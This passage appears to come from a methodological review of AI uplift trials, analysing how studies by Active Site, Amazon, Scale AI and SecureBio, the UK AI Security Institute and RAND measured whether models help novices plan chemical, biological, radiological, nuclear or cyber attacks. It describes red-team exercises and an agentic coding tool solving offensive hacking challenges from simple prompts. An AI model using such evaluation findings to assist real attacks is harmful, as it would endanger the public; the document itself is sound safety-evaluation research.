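| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners assumed that 53% of participants would succeed at cell culture without AI, and 55% did. They were far too optimistic about the other two core tasks. For virus production, they expected 42% to succeed without AI and 63% with it, but the actual rates were 12% and 18%. For cloning, they expected 58.5% and 85.5%, the largest gain for any core task, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. Much of the trial's planned ability to detect an effect therefore depended on large gains from AI that did not occur.

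The forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% for the control arm was close to the actual rate, but they too expected AI to double the rate, to 16%.

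Completions were this rare even though Hong and colleagues had made one task easier to pass. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the registered figure. They explained that staff had given participants too little starting material for the original threshold to be fair, and they set the new one to match what staff themselves could achieve. They did this before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either result. They report completions only at the lower threshold. The original threshold would have given at most nine completions and possibly fewer, and a lower number would have made an effect even harder to detect.

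### Does the null result reassure?

In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote that the result points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, on which models were already outscoring virologists. He added that the result gives later trials a measured baseline for novices, which experts had disagreed about. But he warned that a trial like this may understate how much models can help people outside it, and that it can't be the only basis for judging risk.

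The trial's results are more reassuring than its low power might suggest. The low completion rate makes the risk *ratio* very uncertain (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), but the risk *difference* is much more precise, because when few people succeed in either arm, the two success rates can't be far apart. Its 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Righetti's proposed threshold for laboratory help, a 10-point increase among science graduates, is above that range. Most of the participants were still undergraduates, but this trial, unlike RAND's and Reflection's, was large enough to provide evidence against an increase of that size.

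The trial can't rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13%. Whether that would be tolerable depends on how many people might try and how well these tasks represent the real work.

The trial's design made the work easier in some ways, and harder in others, than it would be for someone working alone. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it simplified some tasks. But participants had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Many may not have learned to use the models well. Two in five of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Still, the people who used the models most, or uploaded the most images, did not do significantly better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful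 resource.

*From Protocol to Pipette* compares the trial with one of on-screen biology tasks, in which AI helped novices far more, and concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The results for individual tasks don't fit this pattern as clearly. AI seems to have helped with cell culture, which depends on practised manual skill and visual judgment, while in cloning the models failed at analysis, which is cognitive work. A newer model could more easily remove a cognitive barrier like this than a physical one.

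The trial also covered only particular models and particular people. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and all the participants were novices. Among people with enough training to complete the sequence 40% of the time unaided, the cell-culture odds ratio of 1.8 would raise the rate to about 54%. That is three times the gain in percentage points that it would give these novices. Nobody in the trial had that training, so the results provide little reassurance about people who do.

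The forecasters seem to have taken the result as modest good news. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the probability at 0.7% when told to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

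They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for an AI arm was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stays at 6.6%, an increase to 11% would match the one in the worked example above, and a repeat with 153 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

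## Amazon's trial across four weapon types: averaging experts' estimates of success

The people who forecast Active Site's trial guessed a whole group's success rate before the results came in. In the trial that Gupta and colleagues published for Amazon in July 2026, experts instead read attack plans one at a time and estimated each plan's chance of success. Unlike an average of quality scores, the average of these estimates equals the expected share of successful plans, provided the estimates are accurate. Nobody carried out the plans, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown.

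### Plans written with AI and plans revised with it

The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and manually checked the backgrounds of the roughly 2,000 who registered. They give the final number as 527, which they call both participants and "red teams", but the group sizes they list add up to 531. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the same exercise, with the same contractor and main finding, but with "nearly 800 participants". If so, some teams may have had more than one member.

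Each participant or team received a scenario that fixed the weapon, the target, the budget and the attacker's background, and then planned the remaining stages. The goal was to cause at least 100 casualties for three of the weapon types, and to obtain material and move it across a border for nuclear weapons.

The researchers divided the participants for each weapon type into three groups. The first group planned for a day with an ordinary search engine, then revised the plan with an AI model in a second session. The second group planned for a day with the search engine and did not revise the plan. The third group had the model from the start. *Generative uplift* is the difference between plans written from scratch with and without the model. *Revisionist uplift* is the difference between the revised plans and the same people's originals.

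The revisionist comparison has no proper control, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The second session lasted four hours, and some people would have improved their plans in that time with only a search engine. In the small Los Alamos laboratory trial, people without AI also did better once they had a second attempt. Some of the improvement in the revisionist figures therefore probably came from the extra time rather than the model.

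At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The operational experts specialised in terrorism, organised crime or security work. The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales. Both panels estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that each stage would work, that the whole plan would deliver the weapon, and that it would cause mass casualties. They were told to allow for the participants' limited time and not to mark a plan down for brief notes where a real attacker could have supplied the detail.

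### Two rules for judging a model

Under Amazon's safety framework, a model reaches the capability threshold if its expert-level instruction gives a non-expert "material uplift", enough to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A year before the new trial, Amazon had no human trial to test whether a model did this. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts scored that model's own answers to 120 prompts. For the new trial, Gupta and colleagues turned the two quoted phrases into numerical rules.

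Under the first rule, uplift is material if AI raises the average on at least one measure by 10% of the scale or more, and the rise is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both conditions have to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

The second rule concerns reliability. The researchers averaged the estimated chance of success over all the plans that involved AI, separately for the technical and operational graders, and took the lower average. A model fails the safety test if that average reaches a rate drawn from historical plots.

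Two further tests were for expert-level, interactive instruction, and the model met both for every weapon type. Amazon's overall standard requires a model to meet all the tests at once.

| | Material uplift | Chance of delivery | Historical rate | Chance of mass casualties | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 26% | 2.6% | 4% |
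| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | No | 8% | 17% | | |

Only the radiological plans met both rules. The written results describe a significant technical gain in radiological plans written from scratch, but they do not describe the matching gain in revised plans that the first rule requires. Revised chemical plans improved on operational measures, though not by enough to count, and showed no technical gain. For at least one weapon type, the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions, which a trial with only one of the two comparisons would have missed.

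A rating of expert-level instruction was a poor guide to uplift. Graders gave this rating to 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed technical uplift. Amazon responded by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating its content filters. According to Gupta and colleagues, the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

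### What an average of probabilities gives that an average score does not

Suppose that plan $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of succeeding. The expected number of successes among $n$ plans is the sum of these probabilities, so the expected share of successes is their average:

$$E[\text{share of successes}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

This holds however widely the probabilities vary. Two plans with 10% and 90% chances of success have an expected total of one success, the same as two plans with 50% chances. Average quality scores don't determine the number of successes in this way. If a plan needs a score of at least 8 to succeed, two plans that score 5 give no successes, while a plan that scores 2 and a plan that scores 8 give one, although both pairs average 5.

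The difference between two arms' average probabilities therefore directly estimates the risk difference, without any pass mark or bell curve. It can also reveal changes that a count of successes would miss. If the chance of success rises from 2% to 4% in groups of 45, the expected number of successes rises only from 0.9 to 1.8, a difference too small to detect by counting. If experts judged every plan accurately, their average estimate would still double.

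All of this depends on the estimates being *calibrated*, which means that about one in ten of the plans given a 10% chance would succeed, about half of those given 50%, and so on. The average alone can be accurate even if the individual estimates are not, as long as their errors cancel out. If the experts share a tendency to guess too high or too low, the average will be too high or too low as well.

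### Two panels that disagree

The two panels answered the same questions about each whole plan, and for some weapon types their averages were far apart.

| | Technical graders | Operational graders |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical: delivery | 11% | 23% |
| Chemical: mass casualties | 11% | 19% |
| Biological: delivery | 7% | 25% |
| Biological: mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological: delivery | 23% | 25% |
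| Radiological: mass casualties | 21% | 21% |
| Nuclear: delivery | 8% | 14% |

The operational graders' estimate was more than three times too high if 7% of the biological plans would have delivered a weapon, and the technical graders' estimate was far too low if 25% would have. The choice of panel also affects the conclusion. By the operational graders' estimates, the biological plans' chance of delivering a weapon is within a percentage point of the historical rate, and their chance of causing mass casualties is almost five times the historical rate.

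Taking the lower figure makes sense if each panel mainly noticed the obstacles in its own field. A plan has to get past both kinds of obstacle, and its chance of doing that can't be higher than its chance of getting past either kind alone. But then the lower figure is the most the true chance could be, and the true chance could be well below it. If the two kinds of obstacle were independent, the chances would multiply. For radiological delivery, 23% times 25% is just under 6%, which is below the historical rate of 7%. The plans would then no longer meet the rule for delivery, though they would still meet it for mass casualties.

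The close agreement on radiological delivery results partly from averaging the estimates of two panels that disagreed about which kind of plan was more likely to succeed. Technical graders gave plans written from scratch a 28% chance of success and revised plans 17%, while operational graders gave them 21% and 28%.

The researchers could also have missed disagreements within a panel. They called in another grader when two estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. This threshold works well in the middle of the scale, but near the bottom, estimates of 2% and 25%, for example, would not bring in another grader even though they differ more than tenfold.

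### How accurate the estimates might be

The historical plots allow a rough check. Technical graders gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivery and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every plan that delivered its weapon would cause at least 100 casualties. In the historical data, attackers used a chemical agent in 214 cases and caused that many casualties in 11 of them, about 5%. Some gap is expected, because every plan in the trial aimed at mass casualties and many past plots presumably did not, but this one is very large, which suggests that graders may have given too little weight to what goes wrong after delivery.

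Active Site's trial comes closest to testing expert estimates against real outcomes, although the tasks were harmless and the experts were forecasting a group's results, not judging written plans. The median forecast from the virologists surveyed by Parry and colleagues was about four and a half times too high for novices without AI and nearly eight times too high for novices with it. Hong and colleagues also overestimated the completion rate, even after consulting experts and running pilot tests. If Amazon's graders overestimated by a factor of four and a half, the true figure for radiological delivery would be about 5%, again below the historical rate.

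A comparison between arms can still be useful despite such errors, depending on the kind of error. Suppose the true chances are 2% without AI and 6% with it. Graders who double every estimate would report 4% and 12%, which preserves the risk ratio of 3 but doubles the risk difference. Graders who add five points to every estimate would report 7% and 11%, which preserves the risk difference of 4 points but cuts the ratio to about 1.6. An error that affects only one arm distorts both measures. This is the main concern with AI, because fluent writing may make a plan look more workable than it is. Facilitators had all participants write in the same narrative form and removed remarks that mentioned the model, which helped keep graders blind but could not remove differences in fluency.

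Without carrying out any plans, the researchers could check whether a grader's estimates were consistent, but not whether they were accurate. They told graders to judge each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so multiplying the stage estimates should give roughly the estimate for the whole plan. A grader who gave each of five stages 60%, which implies about 8% overall, but gave the whole plan 25% would have contradicted themselves.

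### One average, two very different groups

Averaging loses information even when the estimates are perfectly calibrated. Ninety of the chemical plans involved AI, and their average chance of delivery was 11%. Here are two invented groups of 90 plans that would both produce that average.

| | Every plan at 11% | 10 plans at 91%, 80 plans at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success | 11% | 11% |
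| Expected successes | about 10 | about 10 |
| Plans more likely to work than not | 0 | 10 |
| Average if a better model multiplies every plan's odds by five | 38% | 15% |

Both groups pose the same risk now, but everyone in the first group is fairly near success, so one more improvement in the model more than triples that group's success rate. In the second group, one participant in nine has a strong plan, and the other eight are so far from success that the same improvement barely helps them.

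The two groups also call for different follow-up. With ten strong plans, researchers could read the chat logs to see whether the model supplied what made those plans work or whether the writers would have managed without it. With 90 equally weak plans, no one participant stands out for study, and the sensible response is to test the next model soon. Amazon's graders estimated each plan's chance of success, so there are data that could distinguish these cases, but the published tables of success estimates give only averages.

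### A gain of a tenth of the scale

Minimum-gain rules exist because a large trial can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. Gupta and colleagues required both comparisons to pass to be confident that an improvement was substantive and not just noise. Their rule also avoids a weakness of Anthropic's ratios of average scores, which rise when the control arm does badly. But they did not explain why the minimum should be 10% of the scale.

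On an 11-point scale, 10% of the range is one point, and the rule treats a one-point gain at the bottom of the scale the same as one near success. The rule shares this flaw with the mean gain because it only sets a minimum for that gain.

For the probability estimates, 10% of the range is 10 percentage points, the same increase that Righetti proposed as a threshold for laboratory help. Percentage points are a more meaningful unit, but a 10-point gain can be impossible when success is rare. Technical graders gave AI-assisted biological plans a 7% chance of delivery and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. Even if the plans written without AI had no chance of either, the gains would be 7 and 2.6 points, so neither could have met the rule's 10-point threshold. A rise from 0.1% to 2.6% in the chance of mass casualties would multiply the expected number of successful attacks by 26 and still count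 as immaterial.

A gain measured at a single stage could still trigger the rule, but its effect on the overall chance of success depends less on its size than on which stage improves. The rule treats equal gains the same at every stage. If a plan has one weak stage with a 10% chance of working and three strong stages at 90% each, its overall chance is 7.3%. Adding ten points to the weak stage doubles that to 14.6%, while adding ten points to one of the strong stages raises it only to 8.1%.

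Requiring both comparisons to pass makes false alarms rarer but missed effects more common. A model that helped people to write plans from scratch but not to revise them would not count as providing material uplift, however large the first effect, even though an attacker needs only one kind of help. If the true gain on a measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured gain will also fall short by chance about half the time, and the measure has to pass in both comparisons. However, passing on any one measure is enough, so a model with broad effects has many chances to be caught. OpenAI, which worried more about false negatives than false positives in its own trial, might have preferred to require only one of the two comparisons to pass.

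### Past plots as a benchmark

The word "reliably" in Amazon's threshold needs some standard, and historical success rates have the advantage of coming from real attackers. Gupta and colleagues took three of the four sets of figures from a database of terrorism-related events. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN*, when it covered 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Ackerman is also an author of the Amazon study. The nuclear figure comes from a separate dataset of thefts and losses.

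| | Cases | Agent used, or material not recovered | At least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |
| Nuclear | 23 | 4 (17%) | |

The historical rate of mass casualties for biological and radiological weapons is zero, so any plan with a chance above zero would have exceeded it. The researchers therefore used smaller incidents to set an upper bound. Four biological cases had at least 10 casualties, which gave a benchmark of 4%, and one radiological case had 50, which gave a benchmark of 2%.

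The benchmarks differ so much that the same estimate can exceed the benchmark for one weapon type and fall short for another. A 23% chance of delivery exceeds the 7% benchmark for radiological weapons but would have fallen short for chemical and biological ones. The chemical plans' 11% is below the 55% chemical benchmark but would have exceeded the radiological one. The rule is most lenient where past attackers succeeded most often, which is odd for a safety test. A model could give chemical attackers a 50% chance of delivering a weapon without reaching the benchmark.

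Some of the rates are also very uncertain. With 3 successes in 42 cases, the radiological rate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to about 19%. The estimate of 23% is above that range, so it exceeds the past success rate despite the uncertainty. The nuclear interval runs from 5% to 39%, which includes the estimate of 8%, so the data can't show whether those plans were more or less likely to succeed than past attempts.

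The recorded success rates are probably too high, because a plot that someone quietly abandoned is much less likely to be recorded than one that ended in an attack. That would make the test too lenient. *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025), from START, the terrorism research centre that maintains the database, suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about attackers' capabilities than successful ones do. The database also leaves out crimes with purely personal or criminal motives, according to War on the Rocks, a security website that described it before its release. The nuclear cases begin after a theft or transfer, whereas anyone following the trial's plans would still have to obtain the material. That makes the nuclear benchmark too high for a fair comparison, although the absence of thefts that nobody noticed would lower it.

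A more basic problem is that the reliability rule uses only the plans that involved AI, so it measures how good those plans were rather than how much the model improved them. If radiological plans written without AI also had a 23% chance of delivery, the model would have met the rule without adding anything. A model that raised that chance from 1% to 50% for chemical plans would not have met it.

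The requirement for material uplift is meant to supply the missing comparison, but a model can satisfy the two rules on different measures. It could improve the accuracy of one stage by a point, and its users' plans could exceed the historical rate for delivery, even if the model hadn't changed the chance of delivery. The experts also estimated that chance for plans written without AI. Subtracting the average of those estimates from the average for plans written with AI would directly estimate the model's effect on delivery, though all the doubts about calibration would still apply.

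### Why only people with a little training

For every weapon type except nuclear, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a relevant degree. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they could not act on a model's instructions, so giving them a model would add little risk. They set no minimum for the nuclear scenario because introductory courses don't teach weapons design and the scenario was mainly about smuggling.

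Amazon gave two reasons for excluding people with more training. First, skilled people can already plan an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with uplift and inflate the measured effect. Second, most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The second reason accurately describes current policy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that published thresholds typically concern people with limited scientific expertise. START's review also found that violent groups have generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

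The first reason is weaker because participants' existing ability is present in both arms and cancels out when the arms are compared. If skilled people could succeed without help, they would have little to gain, so including them would make the measured gain smaller. The worry about inflation does apply to the reliability rule, which doesn't subtract a control arm's results.

Excluding people with a degree in biology or a related field also removes the participants most likely to be near the threshold. Someone with a biology degree and no experience of weapons may be able to do most of the work and need help with only one stage. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* considers both high-skill and low-skill attackers. Amazon's trial found no material biological uplift among people who had not finished such a degree, and it has no data on people who had.

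## Trials that use expert performance or feasibility as the pass mark

Amazon based its standard for a reliable plan on past plots. Other researchers have checked whether novices with AI score higher than experts without it, or whether a written laboratory protocol looks workable. Neither standard establishes that a novice would succeed, because experts also fail hard tasks and a protocol that looks workable may not work.

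### Novices and experts on the same questions

In February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 57 novices. It compared novices who could use several leading models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. Everyone worked on a computer, and the tasks came from eight sets.

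Ten participants, mostly without a scientific background, answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. Most questions had a 90-minute limit, and the longest task took up to 13 hours.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and did better on seven of the eight sets. Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The table shows average scores, with blanks where the written results give no figure.

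| | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | | 42.2% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | | 27.8% | |
| Best result among three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | |
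| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | |

On another of the coding tasks, nobody in either arm scored at all.

### What the 4.16 multiplies

The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues label its interval as an odds-ratio interval, and they report that accuracy, after statistical adjustment, rose from about 5% to over 17%. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 5% to about 18%. So accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level, or by about 13 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues list the result as a 4.16-fold "accuracy uplift" in their comparison of published trials, a mistake that matters little when accuracy is this low.

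(The adjusted 17% is lower than every average in the AI column. That is probably because the adjustment estimates accuracy on a typical question, while a few easy questions pull a plain average up.)

The scoring rule also affects the multiple. The virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests ask people to pick out every correct statement from a list, and mark an answer wrong if it contains any mistake. Each question therefore has its own pass mark, and the score is the share of questions passed. Someone tossing a coin for each of five statements would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the unaided novices' 5.1% on the virology test may be little better than guessing.

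Suppose every virology question had five statements, and people judged each one independently. The scores in the table would then correspond to these rates for single statements:

| | Whole question right | Single statement right |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5.1% | 55% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| Experts, internet only | 22.2% | 74% |

AI multiplies the first score by 5.4 and the second by 1.4, although both scores grade the same answers. The first, stricter score is arguably closer to what matters in a laboratory, where finding four of five causes of a problem may not fix it. But on these assumptions, novices went from roughly guessing to being right about three quarters of the time, a smaller improvement than a reader might infer from "five times as accurate". Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements would have to be added to or removed from each answer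 to make it correct. By this measure, the AI arm was closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so the benefit does not depend on the stricter score.

### Beating the average expert

An expert average helps readers judge how hard the questions are, but it is a poor success threshold. The experts got 78% of the virology questions wrong, so a novice can beat them and still get nearly three-quarters wrong.

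The experts also had less time, spending 15 to 30 minutes on a question while novices could spend 90. Some of the aided novices' lead may come from the extra time, although the unaided novices had it too and did much worse than the experts.

A group can also beat the expert average even if none of its members would do well on the whole test. In the virology test, ten people shared 60 questions, with two participants answering each question. Each person therefore answered about 12 questions, presumably half of them with AI. The AI arm's 27.7% is an average over a few answers from each person, and nobody took the full test with AI.

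This matters if a project requires someone to solve several such problems in a row, say five. If every novice with AI has an independent 27.7% chance of solving each problem, only 0.16% of them will solve all five. If instead 27.7% of novices can solve every problem and the rest can solve none, 27.7% will finish. The average score and the comparison with experts are the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues chart the average of the top half of performers next to the overall average, which gives some idea of the spread, but a count of people who solved most of their questions would be more useful.

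The long virology task comes closest to a connected project, since participants did its six parts in order. It is also the only one of the eight sets on which AI didn't help. The researchers think this is because they gave all participants the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The AI group scored five points lower, but with about 15 people on the task, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the lack of benefit on the only multi-part design task should concern anyone extrapolating from single questions to whole projects.

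In real work, people also need to know which of their answers to trust. When novices said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. AI made their confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but a novice who used it and acted on every answer they felt sure of would still have been wrong more than half the time.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. The best model scored 49% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25% for novices with AI, and 61% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42%. Four fifths of participants with AI asked a model directly for the answer at least once, so the novices' scores partly measure how often they accepted a correct answer when they got one. On the molecular biology test, a novice who copied the best model's answers would have beaten the experts' 32.5%. The AI arm's average could therefore rise considerably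 as people learn when to defer to the models, even if the models stayed the same.

Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, because novices scored 28% on it and the best model scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to the back-and-forth between person and model. But a few participants had found questions from the exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

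### Feasible protocols at the UK AI Security Institute

Judging whether a protocol would work comes closer to measuring success than comparing participants with experts does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

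The institute scores protocols from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol is infeasible because it lacks at least one essential component. A pass mark of 5 therefore has a clearer meaning than OpenAI's 8 out of 10, since good work elsewhere in the protocol can't make up for a missing essential component. The institute describes this scale when discussing protocols that models wrote and an AI judge graded. It doesn't say whether the participants' protocols were graded the same way, though that seems likely.

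The 4.7 figure comes from the probabilities of crossing the pass mark, which the institute did not publish. Without the control arm's rate, readers can't work out how many more people succeeded.

| Feasible without AI | Feasible with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |

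An odds ratio of 4.7 is compatible with a risk difference anywhere from almost zero to about 37 percentage points. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI makes a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely". That is roughly right if very few people succeed with the internet alone, but impossible if more than 21% do, since 4.7 times 21% is already 99%.

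The institute's best-known comparisons with experts are averages and involve no novices. It reports that models score up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on open-ended questions, and almost 90% higher on laboratory troubleshooting. The experts averaged 38% on the biology questions and 44% on biology troubleshooting, so the models' scores would be about 61% and 83%. The experts' score also limits how large a relative lead can be. On one set of image questions the experts scored 64%, so even a perfect model could score only 56% higher.

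The institute states that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. It gives neither a success rate nor a result for people without AI, so this shows only that some novices succeeded. It adds that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the two in cell culture. Such a link would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about.

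### When graders pass protocols that would not work

A feasibility mark depends on accurate grading, and grading errors distort the results most when real success is rare. Suppose 2% of protocols written without AI would work, compared with 6% of those written with it, and graders pass 90% of the workable protocols but wrongly pass 10% of the others.

| | Passes without AI | Passes with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
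|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| 10% of unworkable protocols pass in both arms | 11.6% | 14.8% | 3.2 points | 1.3 |
| 10% pass without AI, 20% with AI | 11.6% | 24.2% | 12.6 points | 2.1 |

When graders make the same mistakes in both arms, the measured risk difference shrinks by a fifth and the measured risk ratio by more than half. Most protocols that pass in either arm would fail in practice. If AI also makes unworkable protocols look better, the measured risk difference is three times the true one.

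Zhang and colleagues found that participants' written responses were about 38 words longer with AI and more often set out step by step, though slightly less clear. This supports the worry, already present in Amazon's trial, that blinding can't hide differences in style, although it doesn't prove anything about the institute's graders.

The institute carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check its scores, which most trials of written plans have not done. It doesn't report how many it tried or how they had scored. To estimate both kinds of grading mistake, researchers would have to try protocols from both arms, including some that scored just below the pass mark as well as some above it. Trying only the best ones would show that high-scoring protocols can work, but not whether the pass mark is in the right place.

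### Attack chains that software can check

This problem is much smaller in cybersecurity. In a "capture the flag" exercise, participants break into a practice system to find hidden pieces of text, and a computer can check whether they found them, so fluent writing doesn't help.

RAND's 157-participant trial for the UK AI Security Institute used three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained people. Almost nobody in either arm finished the harder chains. The estimated effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. If about half the participants were novices, each arm had at most about 40 of them, and the 95% interval around an 18-point gain would extend roughly 20 points either way.

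RAND describes partial progress by where in the attack chain AI helped, rather than by an average number of steps. AI helped novices most with the first questions. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue, as opposed to a boost throughout the attack.

Help at the start of a chain of steps raises average progress much more than help at the end, even when both help the same number of additional people finish. In a hypothetical six-step chain, for example, 40% of people pass the first step, and half of those who reach each later step pass it.

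| | Average steps passed | Whole chain completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.79 | 1.25% |
| AI raises the first step from 40% to 80% | 1.58 | 2.5% |
| AI raises the last step from 50% to 100% | 0.80 | 2.5% |

The completion rate is the product of the six steps' pass rates, so doubling the pass rate at any one step doubles completions. But doubling it at the first step raises the average number of steps completed by over sixty times as much as doubling it at the last. A trial that reported only this average would show a large gain from help with the first step and almost none from help with the last.

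As in Active Site's trial, people who pass an early step only with AI's help may be weaker than the rest, so early help may add fewer completions than the table suggests. RAND recommends that researchers focus on the bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly increase successful attacks. This makes sense because help with a step that half of people already pass can at most double completions, while help with a step that one in twenty pass could multiply them by twenty.

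RAND's result on the hard chains was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge from simple prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge, taking under an hour for each and costing less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and used models from around August 2025.

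Nobody could have predicted this result from how far the trial's participants got. They did the work themselves with a chatbot's advice, so their own skill limited them, whereas in the repeat the model did the work and the researchers' main role was to restart it when it got stuck. When a person's unaided score hardly affects the outcome, it matters much less whether they were near the threshold. Sperisen and colleagues did not measure uplift directly, because they ran no control arm and recruited no novices. But participants in the earlier trial almost never completed the harder challenges, with or without a chatbot, so if novices can get the tool running, the risk difference on those challenges could be close to 100 percentage points.

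The results call for some caution, partly because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The practice systems also had no defenders, so a captured flag proves only that an attack worked against an unmonitored system. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include people or software trying to stop the attack.

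## What a pass mark costs: lessons from drug trials and school tests

Most of the trials that counted successes recorded too few to compare. Medical statisticians have long known this problem, and they usually advise comparing the measurements themselves instead of sorting people into passes and failures. This advice seems to favour the mean gain over the risk difference, but it works best when everyone gains about the same amount and the pass mark is only a convention, and neither is a safe assumption about misuse.

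### The case against counting responders

In a drug trial, a *responder analysis* sets a mark on a measured scale, calls every patient who reaches it a responder, and compares the share of responders in each arm. Examples of marks in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) include losing at least 5% of body weight and having fewer than 400 copies of HIV's genetic material per millilitre. Regulators have encouraged the method because a large trial can detect an average improvement too small to matter to any patient. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration gave the example of counting patients who improve by at least two points on an eight-point scale.

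Snapinn and Jiang object that most such marks are arbitrary. If the mark is a 5% weight loss, a patient who loses 4.9% is in much the same state as one who loses 5.1%, but only the second counts as a responder. The patient who loses 4.9% also gets the same result as one who gains 10%.

An arbitrary pass mark is also easy to change. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, warn against trying several marks and keeping the one that gives the most convincing result. This often produces a significant difference by chance, exaggerates its size and makes the confidence interval too narrow. Fixing the mark in advance prevents this, and so does reporting every mark tried, as OpenAI did.

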